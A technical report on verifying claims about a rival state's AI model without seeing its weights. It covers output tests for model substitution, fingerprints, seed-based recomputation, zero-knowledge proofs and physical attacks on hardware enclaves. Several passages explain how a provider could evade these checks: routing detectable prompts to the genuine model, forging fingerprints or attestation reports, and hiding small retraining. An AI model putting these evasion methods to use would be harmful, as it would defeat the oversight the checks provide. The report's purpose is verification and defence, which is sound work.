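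Other tests estimate the share of traffic that goes to a substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which asks a service for random digits or strings. Models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases. The auditor measures how often replies from the claimed model look untypical of it, and how often replies from a likely substitute do. If those rates are 2% and 60%, and 20% of a service's replies look untypical, the substitute's estimated share is (20 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), or about 31%. The auditor needs a reference service to sample from and does not need the weights. But IRIS is sensitive enough to small differences that it separated 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to compression and differences in GPU programs.

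Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that ignores more of these legitimate differences. An auditor with the weights runs the claimed model over each answer and adds up how surprising its tokens are, meaning how low a probability the model gives them. Suppose the claimed model's own answers would average a total of 120, with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual total is 155. The answer scores (155 − 120) ÷ 10 = 3.5. The auditor then works through the following steps:

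1. Find the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings, which shift all the answers together.
2. Count the answers that still score above 3. Answers from another model tend to stay untypical at any temperature.
3. Compare the count with a threshold from local runs of the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. In one experiment the service failed if more than 5 of 200 answers were untypical.

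An audit took 200 requests, cost less than 16 cents in API fees and needed at most eight minutes on one GPU. Mei and colleagues ran two older tests on the same 200 requests, with the same range of legitimate settings: the 2024 agreement test and the method of *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each answer among 100 local ones. On short answers, neither test detected a service that used a different model for 10% of its requests.

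| Test | False alarms | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement test, 2024 | 4.7% | 81% when the substitute answered everything |
| LLMmap | 3% | 95% when the substitute answered everything |
| IRIS | 1.7% | 85% on average when the substitute answered 30%, for models that differ enough |
| API-TAIL | At most 6.9% at 26 honest services | 33% to 100% when the main substitute answered 10% |

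The first two rows come from the controlled trial by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, so the rows are not directly comparable. API-TAIL was weakest at detecting the previous release of the same model. When the substitute came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. State A would most likely replace M with a closely related model, so the 100% figures should not reassure B much.

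### Fingerprints that the owner plants

An owner can also add a fingerprint to a model by choosing secret prompts, pairing each with an unusual reply, and training the model a little further until it produces those replies. To check a suspect service, the owner sends the secret prompts and counts the expected replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* compares this kind of fingerprint to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a special input triggers.

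Chance matches are easy to rule out. An unrelated model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each reply would give three independent ones only once in a billion tries. Misses are more likely, because whoever runs the model can filter out unusual replies or train the model further until it no longer gives them. A match can also be forged. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks meant for a stronger one.

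The method suits an owner looking for stolen copies, but here the owner, A, is the party under suspicion. A knows the secret prompts and replies, so it could train them into any model it wanted to pass off as M. B could choose the prompts itself and have an enclave add them during M's refusal training, so that A never sees the list. But A's servers would receive each prompt in plain text when B used it, so B could safely use each one only once. The fingerprint may also survive in a compressed or slightly retrained copy, which helps an owner find stolen copies but is a problem for B, who needs to know the exact version.

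### Recomputing answers

Recomputation removes most of the random variation because the provider and the verifier share the seed for each answer. The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the finished answer together. The copy returns its scores for every position in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer. The same check could also limit weight theft through an enclave's output.

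In the common sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues study, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. At higher temperatures it multiplies the random numbers by a larger factor. The verifier regenerates the random numbers from the seed and measures how far the token in the answer fell short of the winner:

gap = highest total − total of the token in the answer

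Suppose two tokens score 5.0 and 4.8, their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.4, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5.2, so the verifier expects the token with 5.2. If the answer contains the other token, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain, but a gap of 4 would be hard to explain that way. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with that of honest runs.

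In honest runs, the provider and the verifier picked the same token more than 98% of the time. About 300 tokens, roughly one medium-length answer, were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler shortcut, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The method had more trouble with a 30-billion-weight Qwen model when the provider and the verifier used different chips, because the differences in honest runs were then as large as those caused by a small change in temperature.

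A model makes no random choices at temperature zero, so customers can check an open model this way without a seed. A dishonest provider could respond by running the genuine model only for temperature-zero requests. Under an agreement, every answer would need a checkable seed. To prevent A from trying seeds afterwards until one fitted a short answer, the software could derive each seed from the request and a secret number that A had committed to in advance.

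A provider can also supply evidence from inside the model. In *TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, the provider saves the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and counts how many differ substantially. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 of the 128, below the limit of 38. Three secretly altered system prompts produced at least 67 differences, and different models at least 125, so the method made no errors in these tests. Karvonen and colleagues' version detects a 4-bit copy from two tokens.

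During training of the INTELLECT-2 model, its developers used TOPLOC to check work done by computers they did not control. They rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a check ran up to 100 times faster than the original work.

Saved activations show that M could have processed the text, but not that M wrote it. A could have a stronger model write the answer, then run M over the text and save genuine activations. This matters more to B than to a commercial customer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider doing this saves no money, because it still pays the full cost of running M. State A's motive, however, would be to offer a more capable model, and it might be willing to pay for both. The seed check is therefore more important for B, because M would have picked different tokens from the stronger model.

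### How many answers to check

Suppose B recomputes a random 1% of M's public answers and always detects a substituted answer when it checks one. Each substituted answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked. If there are 300 substitutions, the chance that all go unchecked is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so B finds at least one with a probability of about 95%.

| Substituted answers | Chance that B finds at least one |
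|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

B's chance of catching a substitution depends on the number of substitutions, not their share of the traffic. If M gives 10 million answers a day, 300 substitutions are 0.003% of them. B would recompute 100,000 answers a day, or 50 million tokens at 500 tokens each, which would cost about $150 at $3 per million tokens. If checking a substituted answer exposed it only half the time, A could make about 600 substitutions before B had the same 95% chance of catching at least one.

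The calculation can also be reversed to find how many checks are needed for a suspected rate of cheating. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) considers a provider that cheats on 10% of answers and a check that exposes only 1% of the cheating. Each check then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of detecting cheating, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider, however large the service is.

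Both calculations assume that honest answers never fail the check. If 1% of them did, 100,000 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 31. The 300 substitutions would add three more, which B would not notice. The extra alarms would reach three standard deviations only after about 9,500 substitutions in a day. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help B more than checking a few more answers. B could require stronger evidence before flagging an answer, though it would then miss more substitutions by close relatives of M. It could also pool the evidence from many answers from the same machine.

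B must also draw a sample that A cannot predict. A could publish a commitment to each day's answers, for example the root of a hash tree, before B drew its sample. To stop A from leaving out the substituted answers, the app on each user's device could check that the answer it received is in the tree. B would also need rules to protect users, since the sample would include private conversations. B could avoid this problem by sending its own prompts as an ordinary customer, but it would then cover a much smaller share of the traffic.

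### Keeping the reference copy secret

A will not give B a copy of M to compare with. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that recomputation works for a verifier with the weights, the full text of the conversation and the seed, and that customers of a closed model never have all of these. An enclave could hold them for B:

1. A sends the enclave M's weights, the system prompt and the secret number behind the seeds, all encrypted. The enclave hashes the weights and confirms that they are the approved file.
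2. B sends the prompts and answers that it collected as a customer, or its random choice of entries from A's record.
3. The enclave recomputes the answers and releases a signed report with the number that failed.

B learns a count and a hash, and A does not learn which customers were B's agents. The enclave could run the statistical tests the same way, either scoring the answers or writing reference answers for comparison.

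Only this machine, or a small group like it, would need to be an enclave. The thousands of machines that serve the public could use ordinary GPUs, or chips such as Google's TPUs, which *FlashProve-Next* says GPU attestation does not cover. However, the more A's chips differ from the enclave's, the larger the rounding differences will be even when A is honest, and the more tolerance B must allow for them.

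The enclave's GPU may lack a confidential mode. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes an enclave on the main processor that sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU and checks the results with Freivalds' algorithm. To check that XY = Z for matrices X, Y and Z, the enclave multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, which almost always differ if Z is wrong. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the ordinary method of computing XY takes about a billion multiplications, while the check takes about three million. The check detects wrong results but does not by itself hide the weights from whoever controls the GPU, so the machine would have to belong to A.

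Guo, Qu and colleagues propose that the owner prove its answers instead. The owner publishes a commitment to M, stores a commitment to the scores behind each answer, and, when an auditor picks an answer, proves how far those scores were from the ones a full-precision M would give. The proof can come from an enclave or from cryptography, which is much slower. Because the owner proves only a few answers, the system reduced throughput by less than 1%. Their analysis assumes a provider that wants to save money and explicitly leaves out one that, much like state A, would spend extra computing power to serve a different model.

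### Compressed, retrained and imitated models

Compression changes a model's wording so little that style doesn't reveal it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text by full-precision models from text by 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. In the API-TAIL experiments, services running 4-bit copies passed almost every audit based on short answers. Recomputation detects compression much better because it compares individual token choices. Since compression lowered scores in the Cambridge prototype, B's main worry would be that the test used a compressed copy while the public service ran the full M.

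Small amounts of further training are a greater concern, because A could use them to restore knowledge that M lacked in the test. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 examples, and after one pass through them their test detected the change more than half the time, even on unrelated text. But Ong and colleagues expect slight updates to be much harder to detect from activations than a change of model. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and software faults but no retrained models. An update confined to weapons knowledge might barely change the answers to prompts about cooking or tax, the kind B can send without attracting attention. A matching weight hash is much better evidence in this case than any test on outputs.

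An owner might also adjust a substitute so that its answers resemble M's. Tests that rely on averages are the most vulnerable to this. Karvonen and colleagues found that a simple change of settings defeated a check on the average probability of the answers, while the seed check still worked. If a test uses distinctive prompts, such as requests for random digits, an owner can recognise them and route them to the real M. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open research problem.

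A substitute model would have difficulty passing the seed check, because it has to pick almost exactly the tokens that M would have picked. A substitute that did this on every prompt would in effect be giving the public M's answers, and B would have little to object to. A is more likely to give M's answers only where it expects a check, so B should wait until A has committed to the answers that ordinary users received, then draw its sample from those.

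## Zero-knowledge proofs about a model's results

Recomputation inside an enclave keeps M's weights from B, but both states must trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof requires no such trust. State A runs M on its own machines and produces a proof, a file that B checks on its own computers. If the check passes, B knows that a stated calculation gave a stated result and learns nothing else about the weights. For a long time, these proofs were far too slow for large language models. In November 2026, one system handled a model with 400 billion weights, but proving an answer still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing it.

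### The statement that A proves

Let C be A's public commitment to M's weights w, made with a secret random number ρ as in the insurance example. Let x be a prompt, y an answer, and f the program that runs the model. A proves this statement:

*A knows w and ρ such that Commit(w; ρ) = C and f(w, x) = y.*

B sees the commitment C, the input x and the output y. If y is not what the committed weights produce, a sound proof system gives A only a negligible chance of passing the check. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) calculates that chance as about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model. The system must also let an honest A pass. The system is zero-knowledge if B could have simulated a convincing-looking proof without knowing the weights w, because B then learns nothing about w from the real proof.

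The statement hides w but not necessarily f. In most systems B has to know the number and size of M's layers, which owners also keep secret. *FlashProve-Next* is meant to hide the layout too, but for now only within families of models whose rough dimensions are public. The statement also doesn't hide x from A, because A has to run M on it. Hiding B's prompts from A requires something besides a zero-knowledge proof, such as an enclave.

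### Turning a neural network into arithmetic

Proof systems work with addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. For example, an artificial neuron with secret weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2 and inputs 4 and 5 outputs 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. A commits to the weights and to the two products, a and b, then proves that a = w₁ × 4, b = w₂ × 5 and a + b = 22.

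Even GPT-2, the small model in the 2024 pilot, needs more than 100 million multiplications for one pass, so B cannot check the equations one at a time. Instead, A encodes the values as polynomials and B checks them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and B chooses among 2¹²⁴ points, a false claim passes with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³². Many systems check long sums with a procedure called sumcheck. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion products takes 30 rounds.

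A can produce a proof without B's live participation by replacing B's random choices with a hash of everything A has committed to so far. A cannot predict the hash before fixing its messages, and the finished proof is a file that anyone can check later. But A could keep changing its messages until it got a hash that let a false proof pass, so the chance of this happening on each attempt has to be tiny. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), it is about 1 in 10³¹.

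Calculations in these systems also wrap round at a fixed prime number, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 31, for example, 33 and 2 are the same number, so a cheat could pass off one as the other. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, small enough to make the arithmetic fast, but a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach about 540 million. Solberg therefore adds limits to the equations so that no value can wrap unnoticed. In Solberg's tests, a slightly looser limit would have let through a forgery that changed every token a small model generated.

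Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, is harder to prove. It uses softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 and 1 become 7.39 ÷ 10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72 ÷ 10.11 = 0.27. A can prove that a ÷ b = c by proving that b × c = a, within a rounding limit, but the exponential has no exact form in additions and multiplications. Wang's system replaces it with a public table of 65,536 inputs and results, and A proves that each pair it used is in the table. Wang found that this changed perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

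Each lookup takes little compute, but a large model needs a great many. Sable makes 108 billion lookups, or about 26 million per token, to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. Longer texts take more work per token, because every token needs a score for every earlier one. Sable took 1.57 times as long to prove a single text of 16,384 tokens as it did to prove four texts of 4,096.

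### What rounding to integers changes

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies between runs, so f(w, x) has no single value to prove. Most provers instead use an integer version of the model with every rounding step fixed, which is a slightly different model. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions' accuracy was within 1.6 points of the originals' on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

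FlashProve, the system that proved the 400-billion-weight model, also uses integers. Anthropic and academic collaborators developed it, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

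A proof about the integer M is evidence only about that version. The integer M, like the compressed copy in the Cambridge prototype, might pass a test that the 16-bit M would fail, so the agreement would have to require A to serve exactly the version the proof covers. This is possible but can be slower. Solberg's server for the integer model ran as fast as an ordinary 8-bit server with a single user, and at 79% of the ordinary server's speed when generating answers for 32 users at once.

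*FlashProve-Next*, an independent researcher's system despite its name, leaves the served model in floating point. The prover checks randomly chosen pieces of the run and allows each a small rounding error. By default, a proof can pass when nearly half the computation is wrong, or when another model chose nearly half the tokens in an answer. A provider who mixed two models within these limits would save at most half the cost, but state A might need far fewer than half the tokens to pass on knowledge that M lacks. Lowering both limits to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

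### From one answer to a benchmark score

For a whole test, let D be a public commitment to n questions x₁ to xₙ and their correct answers a₁ to aₙ. Let g be a scoring rule that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A proves that its score s satisfies

s = [g(f(w, x₁), a₁) + … + g(f(w, xₙ), aₙ)] ÷ n

for the weights committed to in C and the questions committed to in D. The same w appears in every term, so A cannot switch to a weaker model for the dangerous questions, and it cannot leave questions out. With multiple-choice questions, g is a simple comparison. If a second model grades free-text answers, A has to prove the grader's calculations as well.

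South, Camuto and colleagues proposed this use in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), where a model's owner keeps the weights secret and publishes proofs of accuracy or fairness on public data. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without exchanging further messages with the prover. ZkAudit, from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues' *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), also covers training. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. It can then answer an auditor's question, for instance about copyrighted material in the data, and prove that the answer is correct. The paper demonstrates ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are much smaller than M.

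A must register C before B sends its secret prompts, then return the score and the proof by a deadline. A reads the prompts, so B can use each one only once. But both states can check the score, whereas in the 2026 pilot Google had to accept AVERI's scoring.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

According to Solberg, zkLLM needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 in 2024 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through Llama-2-13B. In *Verifiable AI Inference*, dcolley (2026) reports that the proof was smaller than 200 KB. In a later run on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce the proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The same paper proposes a much faster method, in which the prover commits to the whole calculation and opens only a few random paths through it. Committing takes milliseconds, but every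 proof discloses some of the weights, and the guarantee is weaker.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a result from GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor. *zkComposer* (2026) found that adding processor threads beyond 16 stopped helping. Wang's NanoZK addresses this by proving each layer separately and linking the proofs with hashes, so that many machines can work at once. Wang measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width, and projects about 14 minutes for all of GPT-2 if one GPU proves the layers in turn. zkGPT is much faster than that, so NanoZK's advantages are its small proofs and precise tables.

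*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes DeepProve, a commercial prover specialising in language models, as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary serving. The systems published in November 2026 handle the largest models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB and take about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. These proofs are for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token.

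| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 KB | 2.36 s (7B model) | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 size | About 14 min, projected | About 83 KB | – | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | 223 s for 24 prompts | 18.78 MB | 17 s | Yes |
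| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s | Designed to; security proof incomplete |

Solberg divides each proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights in use. By this measure, proving time fell 54-fold in two years, from 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM to 0.56 for FlashProve, partly because of faster chips.

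### What 1,000 prompts cost

At 803 seconds per proof, zkLLM would need about 223 hours to prove a 13-billion-weight model's results on 1,000 prompts. Since the prompts are independent, ten GPUs could finish in about a day, so the length of the test was a smaller obstacle than the size of the model.

These hours are for proving one token per answer, which is enough for multiple choice. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) assumes a separate proof for each token, so a 100-token answer would take at least 25 hours, and 1,000 such answers nearly three years. This estimate is too pessimistic for newer systems, because one proof can cover the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass, as a recomputation can. Sable's proofs work this way.

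With FlashProve, 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens fill 42 batches:

42 × 223 s = 9,366 s, or about 2.6 hours on one H100

The owner also needs 39 minutes, once, to commit to the weights. The proofs total about 19 GB, and checking them one after another takes B 4.7 hours, longer than A took to make them. B could shorten this by checking several at once, because each check takes only 21 seconds on a single thread. If M used 100 billion weights per token instead of 16 billion, and the time grew in proportion, A would need about 16 hours to make the proofs. This estimate is rough because Solberg's mixture-of-experts model took several times longer per active weight than the dense one.

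Proving 1,000 prompts of 4,096 tokens with Sable, four at a time, would take about 17.6 hours and cost about $44. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights. The proofs suit auditors of public models, so A could not use them for M.

### Proofs for the answers that the public receives

To show that it serves the tested model, A also has to prove some of the public answers against the same C. If B asks for proofs of a random 1% of 10 million daily answers, as in the recomputation example, and each prompt with its answer is 1,024 tokens long, FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second gives:

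100,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 931,000 seconds, or the full-time work of 11 H100s

Proving every answer would take over 1,000 H100s. Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times the computing of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load, whereas an enclave usually adds a few per cent. Proving the 1% sample would also produce about 1.9 TB of proofs a day. FlashProve's commitment to the weights covers only about 16 million requests, so after five or six months A would have to make a new commitment and convince B that it is to the same weights.

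FlashProve also proves less about each answer than B needs. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. A stronger model closely related to M would probably agree with M on most tokens, so many substitutions would pass. An optional policy checks every token, but against a looser rule than being M's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts an answer that A has cut short as complete. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the stopping point, but it doesn't hide the weights. *FlashProve-Next* is designed to make these checks while hiding the weights, but its full-answer proofs have covered only models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, the larger with a reduced number of samples. No published system yet combines these guarantees on a model of M's size.

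### Hiding the prompts as well

Two other cryptographic methods can hide B's prompts from A. With homomorphic encryption, B encrypts its prompts, A runs M on them without decrypting anything, and only B can read the answers. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides split their data into random-looking shares and calculate on them together. The number 7 might become 23 on one machine and −16 on the other, and neither share reveals anything alone. The machines can easily add numbers held as shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them or compute steps like softmax. Belfort's *Current limitations* describes a homomorphic version of Llama 3.1 8B that serves one user at a time, with at most 128 tokens of prompt and 513 tokens in all, which is enough for short multiple-choice questions. Wang points out that neither method gives an outside auditor evidence that the claimed model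 did the calculation. A could run a weaker model on B's encrypted prompts, and B would see only its answers. A would need to add a proof that it had used M, and proving a calculation on encrypted data would take more computation than either method alone.

### Whom each state has to trust

Zero-knowledge proofs suit rival states because each can rely on its own software. The state checking a claim can write or inspect the program that verifies proofs, where an error might let a false proof through. The state that owns the model can do the same for the program that generates proofs, where an error might leak the weights. Neither has to accept a chip, cloud service or signing key from the other. Proofs also work on AI chips that have no confidential mode.

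Errors are still possible, because the systems are new and complicated. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A large quantum computer could also break the assumption that NanoZK relies on, while FlashProve and Sable use hash functions, which should resist such an attack better. States that expect an agreement to last for decades would probably prefer a system based on hash functions.

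Even a perfect proof leaves some of B's questions open. *FlashProve-Next* cites an attack in which an owner fills a nominally huge model with zeros or simple patterns, so that it needs very little computing. The proof would still pass, because the answers do come from the committed weights. Test scores would still be correct, but an account of how A used its chips could be wrong. A could claim that serving M took 1,000 chips when 100 were enough, and use the other 900 for a secret model.

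To connect the version of M that B tested to the public one, A would also have to prove the refusal training, much as ZkAudit proves the training of small models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that enforcement of training rules still depends on developers' own reports, and that recent governance analyses consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical at the scale of the most advanced models. For now, an enclave's signed training report is a more practical way to link the two versions, but it requires trusting the chip manufacturer, which the proof was meant to avoid.

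## Whether the hardware can be trusted between rival states

Zero-knowledge proofs leave B's prompts visible to A, so a test that keeps both M's weights and the prompts secret still depends on an enclave, and its result is only as reliable as the enclave's hardware. The companies in the pilots could trust the hardware because its makers would lose customers if they cheated. States A and B have less reason to trust it, since a government can order a chipmaker or cloud company in its own country to help it.

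### Whom an enclave's user has to trust

Five parties could each break an enclave's guarantees:

- The chip designer could build in a hidden way to read an enclave's memory.
- The factory could add one without the designer's knowledge.
- Whoever holds the signing keys, usually the designer, could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, or approve firmware that leaks data.
- The operator of the building could open the machine and tamper with it.
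- The attestation service, which checks reports for users who do not check the signatures themselves, could approve a false report.

With AI chips, the list of what a state must trust doubles to two designers, two sets of signing keys and the factories behind them, because the check described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) needs both an Intel report and an Nvidia report.

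The Gemini evaluators relied on the model owner's attestation service, but B can check the chipmakers' signatures itself. B would find it harder to avoid trusting the operator. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, chipmakers have moved towards enclaves with very low overhead, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attack. Commercial services therefore depend on the chipmaker to keep out hostile software and on the cloud company to keep strangers away from the machines.

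### When one state hosts the machine or makes the chip

Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so one side of such an agreement would make the chips that the pilots used. The risks depend on who makes the chip and who hosts the machine:

| | A's company makes the chip | B's company makes the chip |
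|---|---|---|
| A hosts the test of M | A could read B's prompts and sign any score it liked | A could attack the machine physically to get the same result |
| B hosts the test of M | B could attack the machine physically to copy M | B could copy M |

Suppose state A owns a model and state B wants to verify a claim about it using hardware that signs a report of each test. Someone must certify the hardware's signing keys and approve its firmware. If A does both, its chipmaker can certify a key that A holds, and A can use that key to sign a report for a test that never took place. That report would pass all of B's checks. If B does both, its chipmaker can approve firmware that copies the weights. Neither state could therefore accept the other in both roles.

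Splitting the roles of chip maker and host works as a compromise only if the host, with the machine in its own building, cannot break the chip without the maker's help. Otherwise the host could sign false reports. The maker cannot touch the machine, and if it has hidden something in the chip, the stolen data still has to leave through cables that the host controls. Trask and colleagues argued that a cloud company would usually need the maker's help to break the chip, but four physical attacks published since September 2025 show that it may not need it.

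### Attacks on the memory

A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it stores there. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel weakened the encryption so that it could protect up to 1 TB on servers. The same data now always produces the same encrypted text, and the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads back is current.

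All four attacks exploit this kind of weakness by placing a small device between the processor and the memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) covers WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham. Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap to newer servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest attack.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What it compromised | Makers' replies |
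|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | $50 to $1,000 for this and Battering RAM | Intel's SGX enclaves on older servers | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | The server's motherboard | As above | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on older servers | Intel: out of scope; customers should guard their machines |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation keys, and through them Nvidia's check; keys inside AMD enclaves | Intel and AMD: out of scope; Nvidia acknowledged the issue |
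| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Memory and signed reports on Intel's TDX; AMD's SEV-SNP also affected | Researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing |

TEE.fail would be especially useful to A. The researchers took the signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report for any software on any machine. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia report as their own, which let them run GPU work with no protection while the checks passed. A could use the same method to run M on an ordinary server, read B's prompts, change the answers, and send B a report that looked valid. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand.

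DDRop gives A another way to forge a report. The researchers started a virtual computer with software of their choice, then replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's stricter memory setting stops the attacker from reading other users' enclaves but does not prevent this forgery. The $159 excludes labour and the cost of developing the device, though the team has published the designs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on current servers could only eavesdrop on the memory, and had to slow it down to do so. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

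Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company does not promise its enclaves will prevent physical attacks of this type, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and was preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Kovacs reports that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw behind Battering RAM, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues the same about its memory encryption.

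An ordinary cloud customer can reasonably accept that physical attacks are "out of scope", because the cloud company locks its doors and has no interest in spying on one customer. Between A and B, however, the host is the party under suspicion. KU Leuven (2025) lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways to reach a motherboard, and notes that Battering RAM leaves no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery and access that a government compels by law.

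After TEE.fail, some services began checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, and some are adding lists of approved processors. Both measures would stop A from using a key it took from a server in a back room, but neither would help if the approved processors were in A's own building.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Some flaws let a host break an enclave without opening the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read and change an enclave's memory or forge a valid report. A separate attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software recover data from AMD enclaves (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). In February 2026, Intel published advisories on flaws in its TDX that it had found with Google, one of which could lead to full compromise (SecurityWeek, *Chipmaker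 Patch Tuesday*, 2026).

Makers can often fix flaws like these with new firmware, and B can then refuse reports from older versions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) undermines this defence for one generation of AMD server processors by using software alone to extract the root secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. Anyone with the secret should be able to compute the key for any firmware version, including the newest, so a report from a fully updated machine would prove little.

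The connection to the enclave can also be insecure even if the chip is sound. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a client from the server it has checked to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. B could therefore check a genuine enclave and still encrypt its prompts to the wrong machine.

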